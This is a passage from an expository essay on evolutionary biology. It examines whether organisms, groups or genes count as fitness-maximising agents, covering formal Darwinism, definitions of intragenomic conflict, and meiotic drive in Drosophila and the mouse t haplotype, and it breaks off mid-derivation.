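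The same can happen even when meiosis is fair. Suppose that organisms with two copies of a new allele have a fitness of 1.2, those with one copy 0.9, and those with none 1. While the new allele is rare, nearly every copy is paired with an ordinary one and lowers its carrier's fitness, so selection removes it even though organisms with two copies would be the fittest.

As a result, link VI, which infers that agents are optimal from a population's stability, fails. All agents in a stable population must be doing equally well, or gene frequencies would be changing. But they could all be optimal or all be equally suboptimal, and Gardner and Grafen need link IV to rule out the second case. With fair meiosis but without identical genes, a biologist can infer the direction of selection from the organism's fitness, but not that organisms in a stable population are optimal.

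Gardner and Grafen therefore think that describing a group as an agent is only partly justified when competition within it is repressed. Animals combine clonality with repression of competition. Their body cells descend from a single fertilised egg, so apart from new mutations they are genetically identical, and selection among them has no variation to act on. The maternal and paternal gene copies inside each cell are not clones of each other, and the absence of conflict between them depends on fair meiosis.

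### Why policing is not a group adaptation

Gardner and Grafen argue that policing cannot be a group adaptation, even though it makes groups work better. By their definition, a group adaptation is a trait that evolved under the principle of maximising group fitness, and selection follows that principle only when there is no within-group selection. Because policing is what removes within-group selection, it had to evolve while members were still competing. It was, in their words, "a cause, rather than a consequence, of group adaptation".

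One explanation of policing in honeybees is based on the inclusive fitness of each worker. A worker is more closely related to the queen's offspring than to those of other workers, so she does better if the queen's eggs survive instead of theirs. This gives her a reason to destroy her sisters' eggs whether or not doing so is best for the colony. A trait is not a group adaptation merely because it benefits the group. The argument works best for the origin of policing. Once policing had almost ended competition within the colony, later refinements, such as a more efficient way of finding the eggs, could presumably have evolved for the colony's benefit.

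The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson disagree with Gardner and Grafen about what counts as a group adaptation. Sober and Wilson count a trait as one if between-group selection was the dominant force in its evolution, and they apply this to policing, the mechanisms that limit selection among an individual's genes and cells. Ellen Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, finds no logical error on either side. On Sober and Wilson's definition, policing can be an adaptation of a group that still has internal conflict. Gardner and Grafen's definition excludes this because they want all of an agent's adaptations to serve one purpose, whereas Sober and Wilson want to be able to describe conflicting purposes.

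The two definitions also lead to different conclusions about organisms. In the version of the example where D enters 60 per cent of gametes, selection between organisms is twice as strong as selection within them. Sober and Wilson could call the resulting loss of D an adaptation of the organism, but Gardner and Grafen's proof does not apply, because the within-organism term is not zero. In practice, Gardner and Grafen are less strict and accept the agent description where within-group selection has a "negligible" effect on traits. Clarke points out that such a loose word makes it hard to devise a test that would settle the dispute. Okasha's "sufficient unity" has the same weakness, which the algebra does not remove.

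### Okasha and Paternotte's challenge

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, adopt Gardner and Grafen's method but dispute the ranking of clones above groups with repressed competition. Their first objection concerns link IV, which Grafen proved for individual organisms by assuming that a genetic variant could produce any phenotype, even one that required several mutations at once. If this assumption is acceptable for organisms, they argue, biologists may also assume that several members of a group mutate together, and link IV then holds for groups with repressed competition. The assumption may be less plausible for groups, but Okasha and Paternotte regard that as an empirical question.

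They also find an ambiguity in the claim that there is "no scope for selection", meaning that no gene is expected to change in frequency. The claim could cover only genes present in the population, or any gene that might have been present. Suppose that organisms with one copy each of alleles A and B survive, while AA and BB organisms die. Organisms then differ enormously in fitness, yet the frequencies of A and B settle and stop changing. If only the genes present count, link V is false for individual organisms. Grafen's original definition avoids this by counting possible genes too. A harmless mutation found only in AB organisms would become more common, so there is scope for selection.

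Under that wider definition, groups with repressed competition satisfy all the links, if one grants the argument about link IV. Clones may not, because their members can differ in expected fitness, for instance when some receive more help, and a harmless mutation in the favoured members would then spread. Under the narrower definition, clones do better than groups with repressed competition. Okasha and Paternotte do not choose between the definitions, but they prove that, under the wider one, the links hold exactly when the members of each group have the same fitness.

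Okasha and Paternotte note that links I and III hold in Grafen's model of individuals, under the wider definition, because he assumes fair meiosis. The copies of a gene in one organism can differ in any way, as long as neither has better prospects than the other.

Okasha and Paternotte's last objection draws on the biologist George C. Williams's distinction between a herd of fleet deer and a fleet herd of deer. A herd may escape wolves because each deer runs fast for its own sake, without any trait having evolved to benefit the herd. A clone of aphids that never interact could satisfy every link merely because its members are equally well adapted. Okasha and Paternotte would say that the links hold "for the wrong reason". Their test is to imagine changing the genes of one member. If only that member's fitness changes, the aphids' fates were identical but not shared. Genes under fair meiosis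 pass this test, since altering one of the two copies leaves both with the same chance of being passed on.

Gardner answered this kind of objection in his 2019 reply. The best trait for a member of a clone is also the best trait for the whole clone, so treating either as the agent yields the same prediction. He considers both descriptions valid because he thinks prediction justifies the agent concept. A white blood cell that swallows a bacterium can therefore be described as a cell maximising its inclusive fitness or as part of a body's response to infection. But Williams was asking why the trait evolved, and two descriptions that yield the same predictions may still imply different explanations.

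### Colonies with a queen and sterile workers

Gardner and Grafen's model had no classes, such as queens and workers or males and females, so all members of a group were interchangeable. But William Morton Wheeler first used the word "superorganism" for ant colonies, where most members never breed. Twyman and Gardner (2025) extended the proof to colonies with one queen and permanently sterile workers in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*.

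Since only the queen reproduces, there is no selection within the colony, and the colony passes on genes only through her. Twyman and Gardner considered colonies whose phenotype depends on the queen's genes, the workers' genes, or both, and found that all six links hold in each case. If the workers' genes affect the colony, however, link V may hold only trivially. For example, if workers unrelated to the queen carry a gene for building better nests, she has more offspring but cannot pass on a gene she lacks, so selection has no effect on it. Any positive relatedness between queen and workers, however low, lets selection act.

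Twyman and Gardner use this to explain why many insect lineages with permanent castes of this kind later evolved queens with several mates. Biologists now widely accept that such castes arose only in lineages whose queens mated with a single male, which makes colony members as closely related as possible. In the model, relatedness no longer has to stay high once workers are sterile, so the colony as a whole can benefit from a queen who stores more sperm from more males and raises a larger workforce.

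They also tested link IV differently. Gardner and Grafen had introduced rare variant individuals, which might never end up together in the right combination. Twyman and Gardner introduced whole variant groups, as if a colony had migrated from elsewhere, and suggest that this would give full justification to repressed groups as well. This comes close to the assumption Okasha and Paternotte had proposed. It repairs the proof by stipulating that the improved group arrives complete, without explaining how it comes together.

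Few real colonies fit Twyman and Gardner's model. Only some stingless bees and some ants have a single queen who lays all the eggs. In many other species of bees, wasps and ants, workers can lay eggs that develop into males, and ant colonies often have several queens. Either worker reproduction or multiple queens would restore selection within the colony and make all six links fail. Even when workers are sterile, they and the queen can be related differently to the colony's sons and daughters and so favour different sex ratios, and the resulting conflict can harm the colony considerably. The model contains no sexes, so this conflict cannot occur in it.

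### What the proofs assume about drive

All these models leave out some circumstances in which agents might fail to be unified. Sahotra Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism* (2014), objects that when a trait's success depends on how common it is, selection typically does not maximise average fitness, and probably does not maximise anything closely related. Gardner can answer the first point, because average fitness can fall in his example of the spread of selfishness. But he cannot use his 2009 proof with Grafen to answer the second, because it assumes that no group's phenotype affects another group's success, apart from a limit on population size that applies equally to all.

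Gardner and Grafen leave out mutation and meiotic drive to present a "best case" for adaptation, and they acknowledge that the theory of the individual organism also assumes unbiased transmission. No species satisfies this assumption perfectly. They advise using the theory on the understanding that "Mendelian outlaws", genes that break Mendel's law, are exceptions, at least for the traits biologists want to explain.

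Their result therefore allows biologists to treat an organism as an agent that maximises its inclusive fitness if selection among its genes is absent or negligible. The proof cannot show how often this condition holds, or that suppressors will restore fair meiosis whenever a gene escapes it. Whether they do depends on how suppressors spread.

Fisher's theorem does not fill the gap, although it treats the organism as the agent. It covers only the part of evolutionary change that Gardner defines as natural selection, the covariance between organisms' genes and their fitness. His version of the Price equation for individuals has a separate transmission term for differences between a parent's genes and those it passes on. In the population with allele D, the effect of drive, +0.25, would fall into that term, and under the theorem the change due to natural selection would correctly be −0.125.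 The theorem would therefore still hold if D spread and severely harmed the organisms it treats as agents.

Models without males and females have no X chromosomes and no mitochondria that only mothers pass on, so the conflict in the fruit fly with the sperm-killing X cannot arise in them. Gardner has also applied the agent concept to individual genes, but then the fly is no longer the only agent.

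The best support for the assumption that drive rarely matters is the success of research that relies on it. If driving genes regularly distorted how animals forage or care for their young, predictions based on the organism's inclusive fitness would regularly fail, but Gardner and Grafen can cite many observations and experiments that match those predictions. These results are much weaker evidence about sperm production, where a gene can gain directly by disabling the sperm that do not carry it.

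## The view that genes are the agents

Grafen and Gardner's proofs assume fair meiosis, so they do not cover the fly with the sperm-killing X. Defenders of the gene's-eye view treat the X itself as the agent. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins asked what a single selfish gene is trying to do, on the condition that he could always translate such language back into respectable terms. For the fly, the translation is that X chromosomes that destroy Y-bearing sperm leave more copies than those that do not.

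### From outlaw genes to all genes

The argument begins with outlaws such as the sperm-killing X chromosome, which spread without raising the organism's fitness. Haig extended it to genes that are inherited by the ordinary rules. He argued that an offspring's paternal genes can have different interests from its maternal genes, although meiosis treats both sets alike. Austin Burt and Robert Trivers then collected the known cases in *Genes in Conflict* (2006).

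Dawkins meant his theory to cover every gene, outlaw or not. On his account, the unity of the organism is an illusion produced by a temporary alliance of genes. Gardner and Welch (*A formal theory of the selfish gene*, 2011) report that few researchers went that far, and that most adopt the gene's point of view only for outlaws and imprinted genes. The argument for applying it to every gene is that a theory with genes as its only agents can explain both drive and adaptations such as the eye, whereas a theory of organisms needs something extra to explain drive.

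Gardner and Welch gave this view a proof like the one Grafen had given for organisms. In their account, the gene is the agent and its effect on the world is its strategy. Its fitness is the number of places in the next generation's genomes that receive their DNA from it. Drive raises that number, so drive counts as selection.

In the earlier example, the driving allele D harms organisms with two copies. Half the D copies are in DD organisms, where each has a relative fitness of 0.25, and half are in Dd organisms, where each has 2.25. The average is 1.25, so the frequency of D rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625. The calculation for organisms reached the same figure by adding a loss between organisms to a larger gain within them. The calculation for genes has only one term, so the whole change counts as natural selection.

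All six links between selection and optimisation hold when the agents are genes, including the two that fail for groups with repressed competition. Those two fail for organisms because of cases like the allele that raises fitness only in two copies. But Gardner and Welch evaluate a gene's options against the current population. A rare copy of that allele would do worse in that population than a copy of the ordinary allele, so the ordinary copies already have the best available option.

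### An allele or a stretch of DNA

Dawkins's selfish gene was all the copies of a particular allele, spread over many bodies. Gardner and Welch instead take the agent to be one physical piece of DNA in one body, because an optimisation program must distinguish the agent from its strategies. An allele comes with a particular effect, so it resembles a strategy more than something that could choose one. A piece of DNA could have had a different sequence, and one can imagine it "deciding" which protein to encode. They consider a compromise, a cloud of copies descended from the same ancestral piece, but find it hard to see how such a statistical object could cause anything.

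The choice affects whether genes are selfish at all. In the earlier case, a gene causes an animal to give up one offspring so that its full sibling can raise three more. If the agent is the allele, it is helping itself. If the agent is the copy in the helper's body, that copy loses and a copy in another body may gain, which is altruism by the usual definition. Gardner and Welch therefore think the selfish gene is misnamed. In their view, a gene maximizes its inclusive fitness, as an organism does, and may be altruistic or even spiteful. On this account, Dawkins's attempt to reduce animal altruism to the selfishness of genes fails.

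Haig's account of conflict between maternal and paternal genes also requires genes to be physical pieces of DNA, as Gardner pointed out in his reply to Okasha, who sides with Dawkins on this question. Each piece of DNA came from one parent, but an allele has no single parent of origin because it came from the mother in some animals and from the father in others.

An animal can inherit the same allele from both parents. The maternal copy's relatedness to a half-sibling on the mother's side is 1/2 and the paternal copy's is zero, so the two copies favour different amounts of help although their sequences are identical. An allele can hardly be in conflict with itself, which is a problem for the view that alleles are the agents. A defender of that view might reply that an allele can carry a conditional rule, such as "help if inherited from the mother". That rule would predict the same behaviour,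 but explaining why it evolved requires asking what each copy stands to gain, so the explanation still depends on the physical genes.

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) reviews Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name. In the review, Daniel Dennett follows George Williams in arguing that a gene is the information a DNA strand carries and is distinct from the strand itself, just as a poem is distinct from any page it is printed on. This definition suits questions about what lasts through evolution, but it cannot distinguish the parties to Haig's conflict, because identical sequences from different parents carry the same information. Godfrey-Smith treats genes as small material parts of organisms, so he agrees with Gardner about what a gene is, although he dislikes calling it an agent.

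According to the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), Godfrey-Smith also concludes that genes are not the lasting units of heredity that Dawkins took them to be. When gametes form, paired chromosomes swap segments, and the cuts can fall in the middle of a gene. This weakens the argument that genes must be the agents because they outlive organisms. It weakens Gardner's version less, since there a gene is any length of DNA capable of some function and need not persist for ages to have relatives and descendants.

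### When two genes are in conflict

Burt and Trivers catalogued intragenomic conflicts without defining the term. Gardner and Úbeda (2017) offer a definition in *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*. Two genes in the same organism are in conflict over a trait if they have different optimal values for it. A gene's optimal value is the one that would maximise its inclusive fitness if it had full control of the trait.

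The calculation for a gene *a* uses a longer form of Hamilton's rule. If a change in the trait affects several individuals, the change in the gene's inclusive fitness is

Δ*H*ₐ = Σⱼ Δ*α*ₐⱼ *r*ₐⱼ,

where Δ*α*ₐⱼ is the effect on the reproductive success of individual *j*, as estimated from gene *a*'s position, and *r*ₐⱼ is the gene's relatedness to that individual. The sum runs over the organism itself and everyone its behaviour affects. Selection on the gene favours the change if the total is positive.

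Two genes are in conflict when a change in a trait has a positive total for one and a negative total for the other, so that selection on the two genes pulls the trait in opposite directions. If the totals are 2 and 1, they differ, but selection on both genes favours the change, so there is no conflict.

Imagining that each gene controls the trait is only a way to find out what would be best for that gene. Biologists call what would be best for each gene the "battleground" of a conflict, and the trait that evolves its "resolution". Predicting the resolution also requires a model of how the genes share control, which Gardner and Úbeda do not provide.

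Their definition is narrower than the one biologists have used most widely, which Laurence Hurst and two colleagues proposed in 1996. Under the 1996 definition, two genes are in conflict if the spread of one creates the conditions for the other to spread, both are expressed in the same individual, and they have opposite effects. A driving chromosome and its suppressor qualify. But Gardner and Úbeda, drawing on earlier work by Jay Biernaskie, Stuart West and Gardner, object that ordinary fine-tuning qualifies too.

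Suppose that the best body weight for some animal is 10 grams and the average is 8. A mutation that raises weight to 10.5 grams spreads, because 10.5 is closer to the best weight than 8. Once it is common, a mutation at another locus that lowers weight by half a gram will spread as well. The spread of the first gene created the conditions for the second to spread, and their effects are opposite, so by Hurst's definition they are in conflict. Yet if either gene had full control of the animal's weight, its best choice would be 10 grams, so the two mutations have moved the weight towards a value that suits both genes.

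Hurst's definition is easier to apply, because a biologist can do so by watching genes spread. Gardner and Úbeda's requires knowing the costs, benefits and relatedness that determine each gene's best value. Without that information, though, a biologist cannot tell a suppressor from a correction.

Gardner and Úbeda find most other definitions too narrow. In 1981, for example, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby divided the genome into sets of genes with different patterns of inheritance, such as mitochondrial genes and ordinary nuclear ones, and located conflict between the sets. Their definition excludes conflict between the maternal and paternal copies of ordinary genes, which are inherited in the same way. Okasha's 2006 definition, which locates conflict in selection among the genes of one organism, excludes it too. There is no such selection when meiosis is fair, but maternal and paternal genes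 may still differ in their relatedness to the organism's relatives.

An organism's genes can therefore conflict even when meiosis is fair, but this need not prevent the organism from being an agent. Relatedness to a maternal half-sibling is 1/2 for the maternally inherited copy of a gene and 0 for the paternally inherited copy, and the average, 1/4, is the organism's own relatedness. A trait that gave both copies equal weight would maximise the organism's inclusive fitness. The organism does worse when one copy prevails or when the two escalate a damaging contest.

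### Where genes came from, where they go and where they are

In the formula, two genes' totals can differ because their relatedness to someone differs or because the expected effects of the change differ. Gardner and Úbeda divide differences in relatedness into those involving the organism's descendants and those involving its other relatives. They name the three resulting kinds of conflict after what the genes "disagree" about: their origin, their destination or their present situation.

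They illustrate all three with a male's X-linked genes, which are on his X chromosome, and his autosomal genes, which are on his non-sex chromosomes. In each example, *B* is a fitness benefit and *C* is a fitness cost to the carrier.

| Conflict | What the male might do | Autosomal gene favours it if *C*/*B* is below | X-linked gene favours it if *C*/*B* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Help his mother's other offspring | 1/4 | 1/2 |
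| Destination | Care for his daughters | 1/2 | 1 |
| Situation | Grow a showy ornament | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Suppose females mate with so many males that siblings with the same mother have different fathers, and that a male can help his mother's other offspring. His autosomal genes have a relatedness of 1/4 to these siblings, because each had only an even chance of coming from his mother. His X-linked genes have a relatedness of 1/2, because a male's X always comes from his mother. If helping costs him 1 and benefits the siblings by 3, the net effect is (3 × 1/4) − 1 = −0.25 for an autosomal gene and (3 × 1/2) − 1 = +0.5 for an X-linked gene, so selection on the X-linked gene favours helping and selection on the autosomal gene opposes it. Both favour helping if the cost is less than a quarter of the benefit, and neither does if it is more than half.

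**Destination.** A male passes each autosomal gene to a daughter with probability 1/2 but passes his X to every daughter. Suppose caring for daughters lowers his fitness by 3 and raises theirs by 4. The total is (4 × 1/2) − 3 = −1 for an autosomal gene and (4 × 1) − 3 = +1 for an X-linked one. Selection on X-linked genes therefore favours more care for daughters than selection on the rest of the genome does. Meiotic drive is also in this category, because a driving gene and its partner have very different relatedness to the same offspring.

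Suppose an ornament makes males and females easier for predators to see, at a cost *C*, but brings a mating benefit *B* only to males. A gene produces the ornament in both sexes, and the population has equal numbers of each. Half of all autosomal copies are in males, but only a third of X copies are, since females have two X chromosomes and males have one. The average effect per copy is therefore *B*/2 − *C* for an autosomal gene and *B*/3 − *C* for an X-linked one. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4, these are +1 and about −0.67, so selection favors the ornament if the gene is autosomal and opposes it if the gene is X-linked.

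Gardner and Úbeda describe this last case by saying that an X-linked gene has less confidence that its carrier is male. Talk of genes as agents is most strained here, because a piece of DNA has no beliefs about its carrier's sex. The phrase is shorthand for averaging a gene's effects over all the bodies that carry X chromosomes. This averaging implies a testable condition, because the conflict depends on the gene acting alike in both sexes. If the autosomal and X-linked genes were active only in males, both would favour the ornament whenever *B* exceeded *C*, and the conflict would disappear.

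A single case can involve more than one kind of conflict. Gardner and Úbeda sort every example in Burt and Trivers's catalogue under these headings. They conclude that ordinary, unimprinted autosomal genes, which make up most of the genome, have little scope for conflict with one another. They also conclude that X-linked genes can be in all three kinds of conflict with the rest of the genome at once, so researchers looking for the causes of poorly adapted traits and disease should pay particular attention to X-linked genes.

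Gardner and Welch's proof does not cover these cases because it assumes that all positions in the genome are equivalent, which rules out any distinction between the X and other chromosomes. Gardner and Úbeda's formula is more general because it weights gene copies by their reproductive value, the expected contribution of an individual's genes to later generations.

### Greenbeards and the fire ant

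The greenbeard gene, whose carriers recognise one another by a sign, is the third paradigm in Gardner and Úbeda's classification, alongside imprinted genes and drivers. Biologists have argued since the late 1970s about whether such genes are outlaws. Biernaskie, West and Gardner showed in 2011 that genes affecting a greenbeard trait can come into conflict, but did not make the reason clear. Gardner and Úbeda class this as a situation conflict because a greenbeard gene and a gene elsewhere in the genome differ in how likely their carrier's companions are to have the sign, so the same behaviour has different expected results for each gene.

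*Gp-9* in the red fire ant is one of their examples of a greenbeard. Wilson notes that biologists can describe the killing of queens as the work of the ants or of the allele, and argues that Okasha's principles support both descriptions. Greenbeards usually count as outlaws, which suggests that the gene is the agent. But the attack is a trait of whole ants. Okasha is wary of calling a group an agent when a lower-level description is available, so he ought to be as wary of calling a gene an agent when a description at the level of the ant will do.

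The choice depends on whether the attack also benefits the worker's other genes. Under Gardner and Úbeda's definition, a conflict exists if a gene elsewhere in her genome, given full control over whether she attacks, would do better by sparing the queens. Calling a gene a "greenbeard" does not establish that there is a conflict, because a gene can cause its carriers to recognise one another without harming the rest of the genome.

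### Do genes have goals worth the name?

Wilson also suspects that the goals of genes are too minimal to make them agents. On his reading, *Agents and Goals in Evolution* bases agent talk on three types of fact: goal-directed behaviour, flexible responses to the surroundings, and adaptations. Okasha grants that genes have only the adaptations. Unity of purpose is a demanding condition for an organism, but a gene meets it trivially, since its single purpose is to make more copies of itself or to outcompete its rival alleles. Wilson finds such a weak concept of agency problematic.

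Gardner would answer that the optimisation program requires only a set of strategies and a score, and a gene has both. Replacing personal fitness with inclusive fitness also makes the goal richer, because a gene's best course then depends on whom its carrier meets and how they are related. But a version of Wilson's doubt remains. Gardner and Welch themselves write that the mark of design is many parts contrived for a common purpose, and that organisms have far more room for it than molecules do. A single gene has few parts to coordinate, so its unity explains little.

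Godfrey-Smith criticizes how people think when they describe genes as agents. In a passage quoted in the On Memetics blog post *Reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith on selfish memes* (2013), he distinguishes two kinds of story that people find compelling. In the paternalist kind, a large, benevolent agent arranges everything for the best. In the paranoid kind, small hidden agents pursue agendas against our interests. His examples of the paranoid kind include possession by demons, the parts of the mind in Freud's theory, and selfish genes. He borrows the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" from Richard Francis for the habit of seeing plots and strategies behind every result of evolution. He worries that such stories feel like understanding whether or not they provide any.

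Dennett replies that a resemblance to demon stories is not evidence of error. He looked in Godfrey-Smith's book for biologists misled by agent talk and found none. He also notes that molecular biologists find agent talk useful in studying transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, and that Godfrey-Smith uses such language himself when he writes of groups "dealing with" problems. Veit, in *Agential thinking* (2021), accepts that Godfrey-Smith gave no examples or extended argument for his charge, and tries to supply them. Veit adds that Godfrey-Smith aimed the criticism only at selfish genes, although biologists treat organisms and groups as agents too.

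Godfrey-Smith's alternative is to ask what would happen to a given mutation in a given population. This works for the ornament. Among 100 males and 100 females there are 300 X chromosomes. If all of them carried the ornament gene, the 300 copies would each bear the cost *C* and the 100 copies in males would each gain *B*, so the gene does well if 100*B* exceeds 300*C*, or *C*/*B* is below 1/3. This is the same threshold, calculated without reference to goals. Agent talk may still help a biologist think of comparing the X with the other chromosomes, which is the benefit Haig claims for it. The University of St Andrews' *Publications* page for Gardner lists papers on intragenomic conflict over dispersal, menopause and sleep, so the approach clearly generates hypotheses, whether or not they are true.

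The danger Godfrey-Smith describes is real in at least one form. A biologist who applied Hurst's definition to the animals whose weight overshot would wrongly conclude that two genes were in conflict over body size, when selection was only adjusting it. Checking which value of the trait is best for each gene before calling the case a conflict avoids this mistake, and Gardner and Úbeda can do that while still describing genes as agents.

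A harder problem for the gene's-eye view is that an agent in an optimisation program must fully control its strategy, but many genes and the environment together shape most of the traits that interest biologists. Gardner and Welch accept this criticism and say that biologists must usually look for the adaptations of single genes close to the DNA, for example in proteins. They add that treating an eye this way means breaking it down into a great many separate gene-level adaptations.

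Economy can therefore be used to argue for either view. Genes alone can account for both drive and the eye, but explaining the eye this way takes a very large number of agents, where one organism would do. *Adaptation and Inclusive Fitness* (West and Gardner, 2013) explains why the organism can be treated as that single agent. Relatedness through common ancestry gives genes across the genome the same interests, so they can build complex traits together. Other sources of relatedness, such as a greenbeard's sign, do not align interests across the genome.

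## Do cheating chromosomes produce traits no organism would choose?

A driving chromosome has different evolutionary interests from the rest of the genome, but it might disrupt only sperm production, or it might also change how the whole animal behaves. Geneticists know two cases well enough to check: the driving X chromosomes of *Drosophila* flies, and a variant of chromosome 17 in house mice called the *t* haplotype.

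### Fathers with almost no sons

In 1925 Gershenson started laboratory cultures from 19 female *Drosophila obscura* caught in a forest near Moscow. Most produced about equal numbers of sons and daughters, but one group consisted of 87 daughters and 7 sons. Ferree and Barbash (2007) recount in *Distorted Sex Ratios* that he found the skew was inherited with the X chromosome and appeared only among the offspring of males that carried that X. It did not seem to come from the early death of sons, so the cause probably lay in the sperm.

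Later work on a relative, *Drosophila simulans*, confirmed the suspicion. In *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I*, Tao, Masly and colleagues (2007) found that cold greatly strengthens the skew, and they used this sensitivity to trace the fault to the stage when Y-bearing sperm mature. The X-linked gene responsible, *Distorter on the X* (*Dox*), disrupts the development of Y-bearing cells, so more than 80 per cent of a male's offspring are daughters. According to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, *Dox* probably codes for a protamine, one of the small proteins that pack DNA tightly into the head of a sperm. Nobody has yet found the part of the Y that makes Y-bearing cells vulnerable.

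How much a driving X chromosome harms a male fly's reproduction depends on whether his mate has other partners. Suppose an ordinary male delivers 100 sperm, 50 with an X and 50 with a Y, and a male with a driving X delivers only the 50 with an X. If each female mates once and 50 sperm are enough to fertilize her eggs, he has as many offspring as an ordinary male, but all of them are daughters. If his sperm compete with an ordinary male's, he supplies 50 of the 150 and sires a third of the brood, where an ordinary male would have sired half. But all his offspring carry his X, so the driving X reaches a third of the brood, where an ordinary X would have reached a quarter. The driving X therefore reduces the male's paternity by a third while increasing its own transmission by a third.

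On these assumptions, the driving X gains no matter how many rivals the male has, because he still delivers as many X-bearing sperm as any other male. Competition between males can stop it from spreading only if drive also damages the surviving sperm.

### How a driving X can end a population

Hamilton worked out in 1967 where unchecked sex-chromosome drive leads, and a simple version of the calculation gives a sense of the speed. Suppose that drive is complete, that the chromosome does no other harm and that mating is random. Let *p* be the share of males with the driving X, and *q* the share of females' X chromosomes that are of the driving kind. A son gets his X from his mother, so the next generation's *p* is this generation's *q*. A daughter gets one X from each parent, and driving fathers have twice as many daughters as other fathers, so the next generation's *q* is

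*q*/2 + *p*/(1 + *p*).

While the chromosome is rare, these two rules increase its frequency by about 28 per cent a generation. If it starts as one X in a thousand, half of all males carry it after 29 generations and about 92 per cent after 40. Only one in 25 of the fortieth generation's offspring is a son.

The population may grow for most of this time, since a growing share of its members lay eggs. It collapses when females can no longer find mates. A driving Y would cause a collapse sooner, because every Y is in a male in every generation, whereas only a third of X chromosomes are. Under the same assumptions, the ratio of driving to ordinary Y chromosomes doubles each generation. A driving Y that started in one in a thousand males would be in about half of them after ten generations.

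### Hidden drivers in *Drosophila simulans*

Wild *D. simulans* males usually have normal broods even though many carry drivers, because genes elsewhere in the genome block them. Selection for blocking is strong once males become scarce. If there are two females for every male, the average son leaves twice as many offspring as the average daughter. Suppose daughters average one offspring each and sons two. A driving male with 100 daughters then has 100 grandchildren. If a gene on a non-sex chromosome blocks the drive, he has 50 daughters and 50 sons, and so 150 grandchildren. The blocking gene passes to half of his offspring in either case, so blocking the drive leaves 50 per cent more copies of it among his grandchildren.

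The best-known pair of driver and suppressor is the Winters system, in which *Not much yang* (*Nmy*), on chromosome 3, suppresses the driver *Dox*. Tao, Araripe and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*, found that *Nmy* is descended from *Dox*. The cell copied the driver's RNA back into DNA, and the copy was inserted into another chromosome.

The copy contains two near-perfect mirror-image stretches of 345 base pairs, so the RNA made from it folds back on itself into a hairpin. The cell's RNA interference machinery, which ordinarily silences genes by matching their sequence, cuts the hairpin into pieces of about 21 letters. *Small RNA-mediated suppression of sex chromosome meiotic conflicts during Drosophila male gametogenesis* reports that these pieces match the RNA of *Dox* and of its ancestor on the X, *Mother of Dox*, and silence both. Males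 with neither a working *Dox* nor a working *Nmy* father a normal ratio of sons to daughters, so males need the suppressor only when they carry the driver.

Removing only the suppressors reveals the damage they prevent. *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs* reports that males without *Nmy* lost nearly all their sons at 18°C. Males without *Too much yin* (*Tmy*), the suppressor in a second system called Durham, were completely sterile at all three temperatures tested, presumably because the genes it normally silences then disrupt sperm development. This is an odd case for an organism-level account, because a male needs *Tmy* to be fertile, yet its function is to stop other parts of his own genome from ruining his sperm.

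The contest between drivers and their suppressors continues. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* reports about 18 *Dox*-like copies across *D. simulans* and its two closest relatives, which separated only around 250,000 years ago. *An X-Linked Sex Ratio Distorter in Drosophila simulans* describes another driver, which harms sons as well as Y-bearing sperm. Males that had inherited the suppressors of both the Winters and the Durham systems still produced 80.5 per cent daughters among 4,208 offspring. Suppression therefore applies to particular drivers at a particular time, and a fly population can look healthy while its X chromosomes carry several drivers.

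### Poison and antidote in the mouse

The *t* haplotype is a version of roughly the first third of mouse chromosome 17. Four large inversions, stretches of DNA that lie back to front, stop it from swapping segments with an ordinary chromosome 17, so a mouse inherits the haplotype as a unit. A female with one *t* and one ordinary chromosome, written +/*t*, passes *t* to half of her young, as Mendel's law requires. A +/*t* male passes it to about 90 per cent of his, and *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* gives a maximum of 99 per cent.

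A male mouse with one *t* haplotype and one normal (+) chromosome ejaculates equal numbers of *t* and + sperm, but the + sperm thrash without moving forward. Several genes on the *t* haplotype, called distorters, together cause this. Developing sperm cells are joined by bridges of cytoplasm, so the distorters' products reach both *t* and + cells, where they over-activate SMOK, an enzyme that controls forward swimming. Another gene on the *t* haplotype, the responder, makes a defective form of SMOK that reduces this effect. The defective enzyme does not cross the bridges, so it restores swimming only in the cell that made it.

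*RAC1 controls progressive movement and competitiveness of mammalian spermatozoa* tested part of the scheme with a drug that blocks RAC1, a protein in the pathway the distorters act on. At the right dose, the + sperm swam as well as the *t* sperm from the same male.

According to *The Nucleoside Diphosphate Kinase Gene Nme3 Acts as Quantitative Trait Locus*, the antidote does not make *t* sperm better than the sperm of +/+ males; they outrun only + sperm that the distorters have already impaired. The antidote also seems to be incomplete. If half of a +/*t* male's sperm were useless and the other half perfect, he should sire about a third of a litter in competition with a +/+ male, as the fly does in the example above. Runge, Kokko and Lindholm (2022), in *Selfish migrants*, give the measured share as 11 to 19 per cent. *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice* likewise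 concludes that *t* sperm are left partly impaired. The *t* haplotype therefore suffers a loss that the idealised fly chromosome avoids. In competition with one +/+ male, it reaches about 13.5 per cent of the litter (90 per cent of 15 per cent), whereas an ordinary chromosome would reach 25 per cent.

The other harm is to mice with two copies. Depending on the variant, *t*/*t* mice die before birth or the males are sterile. When two +/*t* mice of a lethal variant mate, 45 per cent of the embryos should inherit *t* from both parents (0.9 × 0.5). Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, found that such crosses produced litters 40 per cent smaller, close to the predicted loss.

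### How common the *t* haplotype should be

Drive in males and the death of *t*/*t* embryos are enough to predict how common the *t* haplotype should become. Let *H* be the share of adults that are +/*t*, and *m* the share of a +/*t* male's offspring that receive *t*. Since no *t*/*t* mouse survives, all the remaining adults are +/+.

A share *H*/2 of all eggs carries *t*, and so does a share *mH* of successful sperm. With random mating, *mH*²/2 of the embryos are *t*/*t* and die. The +/*t* embryos come from a *t* egg and a + sperm, or the reverse, which adds up to *H*/2 + *mH* − *mH*². At equilibrium, +/*t* mice make up the same share of the survivors as they did of the parents:

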